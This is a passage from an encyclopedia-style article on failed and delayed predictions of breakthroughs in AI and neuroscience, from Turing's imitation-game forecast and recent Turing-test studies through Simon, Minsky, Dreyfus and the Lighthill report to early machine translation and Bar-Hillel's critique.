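# Failed predictions of imminent breakthroughs in AI and neuroscience

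## How to tell whether a scientific prediction failed

Since about 1950, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) and neuroscience have repeatedly predicted that major results were close, including machines that think, the discovery of the procedure by which the brain learns, a working simulation of a human brain, and an explanation of why conscious experience accompanies brain activity. Many of the predicted dates passed without the promised result. Some results arrived decades late, and a few, mostly in AI after 2012, arrived sooner than most specialists expected. Deciding which predictions failed takes some care, because the original statements were often vague and most people know them only second-hand.

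A projection is a claim that a scientific or technical result, called the target, will arrive by a stated or implied date. It also has a degree of confidence and a resolution test, which is the observation that would settle whether the projection came true.

Few projections include everything needed to judge whether they failed. The target is often poorly defined. "Human-level AI" usually means a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work people do, but authors disagree about what belongs in that range, so two predictions can give the same date for human-level AI and describe different events. Scientists often don't state their confidence either. One who says "within ten years" may be nearly certain or may think the odds are even, and a miss should count far more heavily against the one who was nearly certain. Some projections are specific enough to check as written. *How We're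 Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) gives the example of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who wrote that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Anyone can check that when the year comes, provided people agree on the test.

Apart from the projections that simply come true on time, four outcomes are worth keeping separate:

- It came true late. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took forty.
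- It has not come true. The neuroscientist Henry Markram said in 2009 that researchers could build a simulated human brain within ten years, and nobody has built one.
- It was too vague to score. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber put an "Omega point" for AI at 2040, and, as Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh observe in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), a reader must first work out what would count as one.
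- The stated target arrived without the understanding it was supposed to bring. Computers now beat every human chess player, by methods that explain little about how people play.

As chess shows, a projection can be late and also disappoint the people who hoped to learn something from it.

### Turing's fifty years

The British mathematician and computing pioneer Alan Turing introduced the imitation game, now better known as the Turing test, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, without seeing either, and has to say which is which. Turing proposed the game as a replacement for the question of whether machines can think, which he considered too meaningless to discuss.

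Turing believed that "in about fifty years' time" programmers would be able to make computers play the imitation game so well that "an average interrogator will not have more than ..." of identifying the machine correctly "after five minutes of questioning". Interrogators would therefore be wrong at least three times in ten by about 2000. He gave no figure for his confidence in this prediction (the 70% is part of the target), and he admitted later in the paper that he had no very convincing positive arguments for it. He proposed testing it by "waiting for the end of the century and then doing the experiment".

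Turing guessed that a computer would need to store about a billion binary digits to play the imitation game well. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so he calculated that about sixty programmers, working steadily for fifty years and discarding nothing, might finish the job. He wanted a quicker method, and suggested writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then teaching it.

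The century ended without such a program. Two cognitive scientists, Jones and Bergen, ran the closest thing to Turing's experiment a quarter of a century later. They circulated their first results in 2025 and published the full study, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, in 2026. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online workers, who each played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human player. The interrogator conversed with a person and an AI system on a split screen, and after at most five minutes had to pick the human. The study collected 1,023 usable games.

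The main systems were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. Both are large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text how to produce more of it. For comparison, Jones and Bergen included an older model, GPT-4o, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. In some games, the language models were given little more than some background information and an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. In others, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa were also told to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

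Jones and Bergen report how often interrogators mistook the machine for the human. Turing predicted how often they would identify it correctly, so the table converts Jones and Bergen's results to the percentage of games with a correct identification. A result of 70% or less meets Turing's prediction.

| System | Undergraduates | Online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 31 | 24 | 27 |
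| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 55 | 35 | 44 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 74 | 53 | 62 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 72 | 58 | 64 |
| ELIZA | 82 | 73 | 77 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 83 | 75 | 79 |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 beat the mark by more than forty percentage points, and interrogators did worse than chance at identifying it. The mark is fairly low, though, since ELIZA fell only three points short of it among the online workers. Jones and Bergen use a stricter standard, counting a pass only where interrogators do no better than chance. They also repeated the experiment with fifteen-minute games and 205 new online workers, who correctly identified LLaMa 44% of the time and GPT-5, a newer OpenAI model, 41% of the time.

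Turing's projection was badly wrong on one detail, the amount of storage needed. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion adjustable numbers, so even at one bit each it would need about 400 times as much as Turing allowed.

How late was he? The delay ratio is the actual waiting time divided by the predicted waiting time:

delay ratio = (2025 − 1950) ÷ (2000 − 1950) = 75 ÷ 50 = 1.5

A ratio of 1 means the result came on time, and a ratio below 1 means it came early. The ratio is more informative than the number of years late. Turing was 25 years late and Simon, on chess, was 30 years late, but Simon's ratio was much higher, at 4. If the result has not arrived, only the ratio's minimum is known, and that minimum rises every year. Markram's was 1.7 in 2026.

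The end date is debatable. In 2014 the University of Reading announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test, which would make the ratio 1.28. Jones and Bergen had also run earlier, easier tests in which the interrogator talked to only one partner. The best version of GPT-4 passed for human in 49.7% of games in their *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), which gives a ratio of 1.46, and in 54% in their *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), which gives 1.48. Only the Goostman claim changes the ratio much, and the chatbot's persona as a boy writing in a foreign language encouraged judges to excuse its mistakes.

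Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, dispute that language models had passed the Turing test. They ran the three-player game with no time limit, using GPT-4-Turbo, and 36 of 37 interrogators identified the machine. As a benchmark, they used Turing's opening version of the game, in which a man pretends to be a woman, and only 16 of 37 interrogators chose correctly. But GPT-4-Turbo was an older model, and the researchers had told it to answer in formal language in no more than two sentences, so the model and the instructions may explain more of the result than the rules do. The length of a game made no significant difference to accuracy in their data.

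Temtsin and colleagues also argue that Turing's figures of 70% and five minutes were a forecast, not a pass mark. That seems right, and it makes Jones and Bergen's short games a good way to check the forecast, whether or not they are a good test of intelligence.

Turing also made a broader prediction in the same passage, that by the end of the century one would be able to "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted". This is a claim about what educated people say, so an imitation game can't settle it. An opinion survey could check it, though Turing had dismissed surveys on his first page as an absurd way to decide whether machines think. Contradiction was still easy to find in 2025. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, accepts that language models now pass and defends the test against six standing criticisms, including that passing it teaches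 nothing about AI. Temtsin and colleagues call the recent claims for such models extravagant and unsupported.

The games are also weak evidence of thinking. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of them and probed knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Without its persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) objects that recent passes were on a very simple version of the test, one at which people do badly. Jones and Bergen reply that simple tricks alone cannot win a three-player game, since the machine has to seem more human than a real person answering at the same moment. This is a fair answer to the charge of trickery, but it does not make small talk evidence of reasoning. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen himself describes the test as increasingly a measure of humanlikeness.

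The narrow projection came true, but took about 1.5 times as long as predicted. The broad one had not come true by its date. Turing did not promise that a machine that passed the test would reveal how thinking works, though anyone who expected that has reason to be disappointed. He expressly allowed for a machine "whose manner of operation cannot be satisfactorily described by its constructors".

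### Copying a brain and explaining one

The gap between producing a behaviour and understanding it causes more trouble in neuroscience, and a few terms help to describe it. A neuron is a nerve cell that collects signals from other cells and, when their combined effect is strong enough, sends an electrical pulse along its fibre. It passes the signal on at synapses, the junctions between neurons, usually by releasing a chemical. Synapses differ in strength and change with experience, and most neuroscientists think brains store much of what they learn through these changes.

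An algorithm is a procedure that reaches a result by definite steps, as long division does. Turing introduced the digital computer by describing such a procedure, in which a clerk does sums from a book of rules and may not depart from them. People who talk about "the brain's algorithm" mean the rules, if compact ones exist, by which neurons and synapses turn sensory input into perception, memory and action.

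Simulating brain activity means calculating what the neurons do from moment to moment, using measurements of the cells and their connections, while explaining it means saying what algorithm the activity carries out and why that wiring carries it out. Turing's paper gives two examples of the difference. A digital computer with enough speed and storage can mimic any machine that moves between a finite number of distinct states, given only a table of what the machine does in each state. Whoever runs the copy need not know what the machine is for. Turing had also written a program for the computer at Manchester, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another number. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one.

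The builders of a faithful brain simulation might still not understand how the brain works, even though they could inspect and alter every simulated cell. "We will simulate the brain" and "we will find out how the brain works" are therefore separate predictions that need separate tests. A simulation has to match recordings from real tissue or the behaviour of a real animal. An explanation has to do more, such as correctly predict what will happen under untried conditions.

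### What lists of wrong quotations leave out

Most people meet failed predictions in lists of famous quotations. Armstrong and Sotala give a typical example, a Boeing engineer's remark about the 247, an aircraft that held ten people: "There will never be a bigger plane built." They give no name, date or document for it. The quotation may be real, but such lists are weak evidence of how well experts predict because of a selection effect, meaning that people are more likely to make, remember or collect some predictions than others. Newspapers print bold claims and later writers repeat them, while a modest forecast, such as that planes would probably get somewhat bigger, is less likely to be recorded.

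A collection of failed predictions doesn't show how often predictions fail. If scientists made a thousand dated projections and nine hundred turned out about right, the remaining hundred would still fill a book, and the same book could be compiled if all thousand had failed. The compiler can also choose examples to support either the conclusion that experts are too timid, as in the Boeing remark, or that they promise too much.

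Repetition also changes a prediction's wording, even in a careful paper on how to judge predictions. Armstrong and colleagues first report, accurately, that Turing estimated a 30% success rate by 2000. Two pages later, their list of examples gives his forecast as "An AI will pass the Turing test by 2000", which omits the percentage and the five minutes of questioning.

Meanwhile, a more cautious forecast by Turing received little attention. IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* describes a BBC radio discussion he took part in in January 1952 with the mathematician Max Newman, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. According to the biography *Alan M. Turing* (2012), he argued vigorously that calculating machines could be said to think. But Temtsin and colleagues recall at the end of their paper that he said in 1952 it would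 be "at least 100 years" before a machine passed his test.

The two forecasts need not conflict, since fooling three in ten interrogators for five minutes is easier than passing outright. But anyone who accepts Jones and Bergen's result as an outright pass must conclude that it came earlier than the 1952 forecast, after 73 years instead of a hundred or more (a delay ratio of at most 0.73), and later than the 1950 forecast (a ratio of 1.5). A list of failed predictions would include only the 1950 one. The safeguard is to check the original wording and collect hits and misses by the same rule, as the compilers of prediction databases have tried to do.

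## The first ten-year predictions for thinking machines, 1956–1973

Five years after Turing published his forecast, four researchers asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 to fund a summer of work on what they called artificial intelligence. They were John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire; Marvin Minsky of Harvard; Nathaniel Rochester, who had helped design IBM's 701 computer; and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories, the founder of information theory. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) called for ten people to spend two months at Dartmouth in 1956. It started from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence could, in principle, be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The group would try to make machines use language, form concepts,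 solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves.

The four predicted "a significant advance" on "one or more" of these problems in a summer, though later accounts sometimes suggest that they expected to finish the whole list. Rochester thought that either of two approaches to making a machine show originality would probably work eventually, but said he did not know "how many years or generations it would take".

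They were more plainly wrong about what was holding the field back. In the proposal, they blamed slow progress mainly on "our inability to write programs" that took full advantage of existing machines, and much less on the machines' capacity. Turing had guessed that a computer would need a billion binary digits of storage to play his imitation game, but the main memory of the 701 held about 74,000.

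People came at different times that summer and mostly carried on with their own research. According to Muehlhauser's (2016) study of early AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, McCarthy said fifty years later that the summer had disappointed him mainly because "AI is harder than we thought". Armstrong and colleagues call the proposal wildly inaccurate, but add that it would have looked like the most reliable estimate available at the time. Their verdict fits the four proposers' easy confidence about language and abstraction, but it is too harsh on the sentence about one summer, because Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw already had a program, developed elsewhere, that could prove theorems.

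### How the early programs worked

The program was the Logic Theorist, and it worked by search. A search program treats a problem as a branching tree, with the starting position as the trunk and each permitted step as a branch, and looks for a path that ends in a solution. Trying every path takes too long on most problems, so Newell, Shaw and Simon added heuristics, rules of thumb for choosing which branches to try. Newell had learned about heuristic reasoning as a physics freshman, in courses taught by the mathematician George Polya (Laird and Rosenbloom, *The Research of Allen Newell*, 1992).

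The Logic Theorist worked backwards from the statement it had to prove, looking for an axiom or an earlier theorem that would yield the statement in one step. If it found none, it picked an intermediate statement that would yield the original and tried to prove that. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the field's best-known early critic, reviewed these programs for the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) reports that the Logic Theorist proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's derivation of mathematics from logic. The theorems were evidently easier for a computer than they looked, since a program by the logician Hao Wang proved all 52 in under five minutes without any heuristics (Dreyfus, 1965).

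The same team's next program, the General Problem Solver, kept its problem-solving method separate from the subject matter of the problem. It compared the current state with the goal, identified a difference, and looked for an operation that would reduce it. If that operation could not yet be applied, the program set a smaller goal of making it applicable. Among other puzzles, it solved missionaries and cannibals, in which three of each must cross a river in a two-person boat and cannibals must never outnumber missionaries on either bank. People find the puzzle tricky, but its arrangements are few enough to list on a sheet of paper. There are at most 4 × 4 × 2 = 32, because each bank can hold zero to three of each group and the boat is on one side or the other.

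Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a checkers program that looked several moves ahead, scored each resulting position on measurable features, and chose the move that led to the best one. A later version adjusted its own scoring through play and beat a former Connecticut champion. Checkers suits this kind of search because captures are compulsory and pieces block one another, which limits the number of possible moves at each turn. Dreyfus reports that a program could explore every possibility up to twenty moves ahead.

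The optimism that followed had some basis. Proving theorems and playing board games were things clever people did, and one technique had worked on both. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) went further and offered their approach as a theory of how people think, which should predict a person's performance on a given task and identify the processes behind it. If they were right, more programs of much the same sort could reproduce the remaining kinds of thinking. Many of their contemporaries also believed that understanding great chess would mean understanding the core of human intellect.

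### Four predictions for 1967

Simon made his predictions on 14 November 1957, at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He and Newell published the speech jointly as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). He told the audience that there were already machines in the world "that think, that learn and that create", and that in a "visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He gave no date for this, but he predicted that four narrower results would each come within ten years. He admitted that successful programs were "still very few", according to extracts on the economics blog Conversable Economist, but he did not say how likely any of the four results was.

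The first was that a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition". IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997, forty years after the speech. Sullivan (1997), in the mailing-list post *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, points out that no major chess organisation recognised the match as a world championship. Simon's proviso about the rules seems to cover that, so the prediction came true thirty years late.

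He also expected a computer to "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". Sullivan's closest match is from 1996, when a program at Argonne National Laboratory solved the Robbins problem, a question in algebra that had been open since Herbert Robbins posed it in the 1930s. The program supplied only the proof, which is half of what Simon described. On the proof alone, the delay ratio is (1996 − 1957) ÷ 10 = 3.9.

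The third prediction, that a computer would write music "accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value", is too vague to score because Simon did not say which critics, or how many, had to accept it. If one judge is enough, the prediction had more or less come true before he made it. In the same speech, he mentioned that the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois was already composing music and that "a competent judge" found the result aesthetically interesting.

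The last of the four predictions was that by 1967 most theories in psychology would be computer programs or "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs". Sullivan thought this hard to assess, though he noted how influential computer models of thought had become by 1997. A generous reader could apply the quoted phrase to almost any theory that compares the mind to a computer. But the prediction was about most theories, and it failed by its date because psychology in 1967 still had plenty of theories about learning, personality and social behaviour that had nothing to do with programs.

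The mathematician Richard Bellman quickly wrote to the journal to complain about the predictions. In their reply, *Letter to the Editor*, Simon and Newell (1958) summarised his view that the predictions were "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist". But a Russian specialist in cybernetics called the ten-year estimate conservative, according to Dreyfus.

In 1960 Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, wrote that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. Machines were not doing so by 1963. Dreyfus called it the first prediction with a deadline short enough for events to have discredited it completely.

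### Good's dates and Minsky's generation

Muehlhauser traced a series of predictions by the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which meant it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989. He thought people could then use that machine to design a better one, and an "explosion" of progress would follow. In 1962 he guessed that this explosion would come in 1978. In 1965 he called it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the century, meaning one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. By 1970 he expected such a machine in about 1994, give or take ten years.

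Between 1962 and 1970, Good's central date moved sixteen years later, and the remaining wait grew from sixteen years to twenty-four. The two predictions have slightly different targets, so the comparison is rough. Good deserves some credit for being unusually careful to give ranges and rough odds, and for revising them in print. His last range ended in 2004, and no ultraintelligent machine had been built by then.

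Minsky's predictions were vaguer and more confident. In 1961 he said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1967 he was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997. By then computers had mastered chess but could not hold an ordinary conversation.

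In a well-known 1960 prediction, Simon wrote that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do". He still expected people to keep jobs that involved rough surroundings, some kinds of unstructured problem solving, or dealing with others face to face, though readers often take the sentence to mean that machines would replace all workers by 1980. It comes from a passage about comparative advantage, the economic principle that each party should take the tasks at which its lead is greatest or its handicap smallest. A machine a thousand times faster than a clerk at arithmetic, but only twice as fast as a labourer at digging, would do the arithmetic and leave the digging to the labourer.

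Muehlhauser takes this context as a reason to doubt that Simon meant human-level AI at all, but that may go too far. Comparative advantage would leave people with work even if machines were better at everything, so the economics does not weaken the technical claim, which was still badly wrong in 1980. The context does rule out reading Simon's prediction as a forecast of mass replacement of human workers.

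The other quotation may be invented. In 1970 *Life* magazine ran an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a mobile robot in California. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and tell a joke. Minsky denied it when the article appeared, wrote a long rebuttal, and said again in an interview published in 1997 that Darrach had made it up. Minsky may have disowned the forecast because it embarrassed him, and Muehlhauser did not find a copy of the rebuttal. But Darrach's article was unreliable. He misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that the robot could roam the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey, said that Darrach had described demonstrations he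 never saw. Minsky's 1967 statement, which is in his own book, is enough to show how optimistic he was.

Some of their colleagues expected much less. Shannon had signed the Dartmouth proposal, but in 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. At a panel discussion in 1961, John Pierce of Bell Laboratories responded to Minsky's bets about what computers would eventually do by asking, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" Muehlhauser notes that most early AI papers contained no view on how fast the field would move. A 1972 survey of computer scientists found wide disagreement. The famous dates therefore come from a few prominent optimists, and nobody can say with much confidence what the typical researcher believed in 1960.

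### Why success on small problems did not carry over

A program that looks ahead in a game has to consider every move, every reply to each move, every answer to each reply, and so on. If each position offers *b* legal moves and the program looks *d* moves ahead, counting each player's turn separately, it must examine about

positions = *b* × *b* × … × *b* = *b*^*d*

The number grows exponentially with depth, which is called the combinatorial explosion. A chess position has about 35 legal moves on average. The table shows the result for a computer that examines a million positions a second, far more than any machine of the 1950s could examine.

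| Turns ahead | Positions | Time at a million a second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | about a thousandth of a second |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 1.5 seconds |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 31 minutes |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 26 days |
| 10 | 2.8 quadrillion | 87 years |

Ten turns is only five moves by each player. A computer a thousand times as fast would search only about two turns further in the same time.

Heuristics were meant to shrink the tree. If a program considers only the five most promising moves in each position, it can look ten turns ahead in ten seconds, because it examines about ten million positions instead of 2.8 quadrillion. But it is hard to tell which five moves are the most promising. A queen sacrifice looks terrible until the move that justifies it, so a rule that discards bad-looking moves will discard it too. Dreyfus reported that every heuristic then in use either threw away some good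 moves or left the tree liable to grow too large to search. Human players somehow avoid both problems. Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves estimated that a person considers well under a hundred positions before choosing a move.

The General Problem Solver's method looked general because it could be stated without mentioning missionaries or logic, but every problem it solved was small enough for a modest amount of search. The missionaries-and-cannibals puzzle had only 32 arrangements, so solving it was a poor guide to harder problems. Computers eventually succeeded at chess by searching enormously faster, helped by techniques for skipping branches that could not affect the result. Simon had expected progress to come mostly from better heuristics.

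### Dreyfus's critique

Dreyfus called his paper *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* because alchemists, too, had early successes that kept them working for centuries on something their methods could not do. He divided AI into game playing, problem solving, language translation and pattern recognition. He claimed that the first three had each produced quick results on easy cases, then high expectations, then very little. Pattern recognition was the exception because it had no easy successes even at the start. He was especially harsh about chess. Newell, Shaw and Simon's program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960, and Dreyfus complained that they kept silent about its poor games while other writers were already crediting machines with good chess.

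Dreyfus's explanation was that people do things before and during a search that the programs did not do. A chess player notices that a rook looks weak without having checked every piece, then starts to calculate. Dreyfus called the noticing "zeroing in" and the calculating "counting out", and argued that computers did only the counting out. He thought zeroing in relied on "fringe consciousness", a vague awareness of the whole board that directs attention to part of it. He said people could also tell what was essential in a problem from what was incidental, and could tolerate ambiguity, settling what a word or a threat means only as precisely as the situation requires.

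He supported this with details from the programs. One version of the General Problem Solver planned its proofs by first solving a simplified problem that ignored minor changes, such as swapping the order of two terms. This required sorting the twelve permitted operations into eight essential ones and four inessential ones. Newell, Shaw and Simon supplied that insight themselves by sorting the operations by hand before the program ran.

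Much of Dreyfus's criticism of 1960s AI has held up well. Muehlhauser read the original expecting to side with Dreyfus's detractors, but came to think the criticism was largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. Armstrong and colleagues call the work very prescient but regret its antagonistic tone, which they think reduced its influence.

Dreyfus overreached when he extended his criticism from the programs of his day to computers in general. He argued that digital computers by their nature could not handle ambiguity, that "the boundary is near", and that real progress on language and everyday pattern recognition would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort". This was a projection too, and it turned out to be wrong. By 2024 neural networks were outperforming people in three of his four areas, all but problem solving, according to *Alchemy and AI*, lecture slides by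 the computer scientist Wollowski (2024). Those networks run on digital computers. Muehlhauser suggests that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with the methods of the time. That reading would make some passages defensible, but hardly the one about entirely different machines.

Dreyfus had quoted a better guess by Shannon, who suggested in 1961 that machines for recognising patterns or translating languages might be organised so that a group of components performed each function together and no single component did an easily described job. That is a fair description of a neural network. Shannon imagined new hardware for this, as did Dreyfus, but programmers later achieved the same organisation with software on conventional machines.

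AI researchers mostly ignored Dreyfus or attacked his criticisms. Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, drafted a long rebuttal, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, with a chapter headed "Liars?" on the charges that Simon had hidden difficulties and exaggerated his progress. Muehlhauser found that the few replies often misrepresented what Dreyfus had written. In 1967 an MIT chess program, Mac Hack, beat Dreyfus, who had written two years earlier that no program could play even amateur chess. Chess programs had improved faster than he expected, but his defeat didn't address his arguments about language or about who had done the sorting for the General Problem Solver.

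### The Lighthill report

In Britain, the criticism affected funding. The Science Research Council, which funded much of the country's academic AI research, asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge who had not worked in the field, to assess it. His *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey*, which the council published in 1973, sorted the research into three groups: advanced automation, meaning practical machines for industry and other uses; the use of computers to study the brain and behaviour; and what he called the bridge between them, which consisted largely of building general-purpose robots.

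Lighthill was willing to support the first two if researchers stayed close to the industries or sciences they served, but he thought the bridge had failed. He wrote that people had entered the field in the 1950s with high hopes, and that their discoveries had not had the promised impact in any part of it. He largely blamed the combinatorial explosion. Programs that worked in a small artificial world broke down when the world got larger, and those that did perform well, such as chess programs, relied heavily on knowledge that people had put in.

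McCarthy replied that Lighthill had left out AI's real subject, the study of problem solving in its own right, whether by a brain or a machine. He also objected that researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. He and his colleagues had indeed listed the inefficiency of trying every possible answer among their topics in 1955, but that is a weak defence if the problem still stopped programs from working eighteen years later.

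Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, defended robots as a way to find out whether vision, planning and movement could work together in one machine. He, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory debated Lighthill on BBC television in 1973. Michie's laboratory had a good example of such a robot in Freddy, which could pick toy parts out of a heap and assemble them. Freddy was impressive engineering for its time, but a table with a few known parts on it is the kind of small world Lighthill criticized.

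The British government then ended its support for AI research in all but two universities, according to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, and did not restore the money until the 1980s. Some historians treat this, along with a fall in AI funding from the American defence research agency DARPA, as the start of the first AI winter, a period of reduced funding and interest after disappointed expectations. Others, including Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, put the turn earlier. Their textbook dates a "dose of reality" to the years from 1966 to 1973, which included the American government's withdrawal from machine translation and the decline of research on simple neural networks such as the perceptron.

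The AI researcher and historian Nils Nilsson sees hardly any AI winter. He calls roughly 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes" and writes that the promise of useful applications sustained overall funding even while basic research suffered. Danny Hillis, who arrived at MIT as a student in 1974, remembered its AI laboratory growing explosively at first and doubts setting in a few years later.

These accounts partly concern different countries and types of research. A British robotics group could lose its grant while an American laboratory working on medical diagnosis was hiring. Settling the disagreement would take funding figures by country and type of research, which Muehlhauser did not set out to collect. The British cuts are well established, but a general winter in the 1970s is doubtful until someone collects those figures.

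The histories differ less about expectations. By the mid-1970s, most researchers had become wary of promising human-level AI soon. A 1977 article quoted McCarthy as saying that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that it would take five to 500 years.

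## Machine translation and the perceptron, 1954–1969

American agencies had turned away from machine translation and simple neural networks before Lighthill wrote his report. Each field had attracted money with a working demonstration, and its promoters had then promised far more than the demonstration showed. In each case critics identified a specific technical obstacle, so we can check how much it actually ruled out.

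### Sixty sentences of Russian

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's New York headquarters, an operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards and an IBM 701 printed them in English. Leon Dostert, a former military interpreter who ran Georgetown University's language institute, had organised the experiment with IBM. Most of the sixty or so sentences were about organic chemistry, for example "Starch is produced by mechanical methods from potatoes". About a dozen dealt with politics, law and other general subjects.

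The program had six rules and a dictionary of 250 entries. In *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, the historian John Hutchins reconstructed how the program worked, largely from accounts by the people who built it. The linguist Paul Garvin limited the dictionary to the words and word endings that the chosen sentences needed, with at most two English equivalents for each. Code numbers on each entry determined which rule applied and which neighbouring entry the program had to check. For example, the Russian stem *ugl-* can mean coal or angle. The program printed "coal" if the ending was *-ya* and "angle" if it was *-a*.

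That rule reflects a real difference between two Russian words, but some of the others were tricks. The verb *yavlyayetsya* can mean "appears" or "constitutes", and the program chose between them using a code on the preceding word. Garvin gave the name Vladimir the code for "appears" because in one of the sentences Vladimir appears for work. The program would therefore have mistranslated any sentence where the verb followed "Vladimir" and meant "constitutes". Garvin also left out negatives, questions and subordinate clauses, and used very few sentences that needed "the" or "a", which Russian lacks.

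Hutchins does not think the demonstration was a fraud. The program ran as described, and with a bigger dictionary it could have translated more chemistry sentences of the same pattern. The general sentences, which the newspapers preferred to quote, worked only because Garvin had written codes for them.

Dostert admitted that nobody could yet feed a Russian book into a machine and get an English one out. But he forecast that "five, perhaps three, years hence" (between 1957 and 1959) electronic translation "in important functional areas of several languages may well be an accomplished fact". The *Christian Science Monitor* reported that IBM and Georgetown expected machines to translate all languages "with equal aplomb and dispatch" within a few years.

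Dostert also guessed that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words, which is 80 times the demonstration's vocabulary with only about 17 times as many rules. The demonstration gave no support for this guess, since Garvin had picked sentences that six rules could handle.

The Central Intelligence Agency, whose director was a friend of Dostert's, then funded a full-scale project at Georgetown through the National Science Foundation. The funding was about $400,000 over three years at first and nearly $1.5 million later. Hutchins reports that the new team studied the 1954 coding scheme for a few months and abandoned it. By then, groups elsewhere in the United States, in Europe and in the Soviet Union had started their own projects.

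### The box in the pen

In 1951 MIT appointed the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel to survey the prospects for machine translation. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) argued that the field was pursuing an unattainable goal. His example was a short story in which a boy called John looks for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen."

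"Pen" can mean a writing instrument or an enclosure where small children play. In a story about a toy box in a pen, a reader picks the second meaning at once, knowing that a toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a fountain pen. Because that fact about sizes is not in the story, English grammar or an ordinary bilingual dictionary, Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" could choose correctly except by a special rule that would fail on the next example.

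Bar-Hillel was attacking the popular idea that a translator could determine the meaning of any word by looking at enough of the words around it. The mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested this in a 1949 memorandum that started much of the research. Bar-Hillel argued that this works for people because they use their knowledge of the world as they read. He compared "The pen was in the inkstand" with "The inkstand was in the pen". The two sentences contain the same words, so a program that looked only at which words were nearby would give "pen" the same meaning in both.

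Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually asked why they couldn't just give the machine the missing knowledge. He called this "utterly chimerical", since it would require a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary. Even that would not be enough, because people can infer any number of further facts from the ones they know. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. Bar-Hillel accepted that a machine might one day make such inferences, but nobody had seriously proposed how.

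Bar-Hillel also warned about what he called the 80% fallacy. Suppose a program settles the meaning of sixteen words in a twenty-word sentence but leaves three possible translations for each of the other four. The sentence still has 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 possible versions. Bar-Hillel expected the last few words to take many times the effort already spent, even if the program had started with tens of thousands of versions and so seemed to have made excellent progress.

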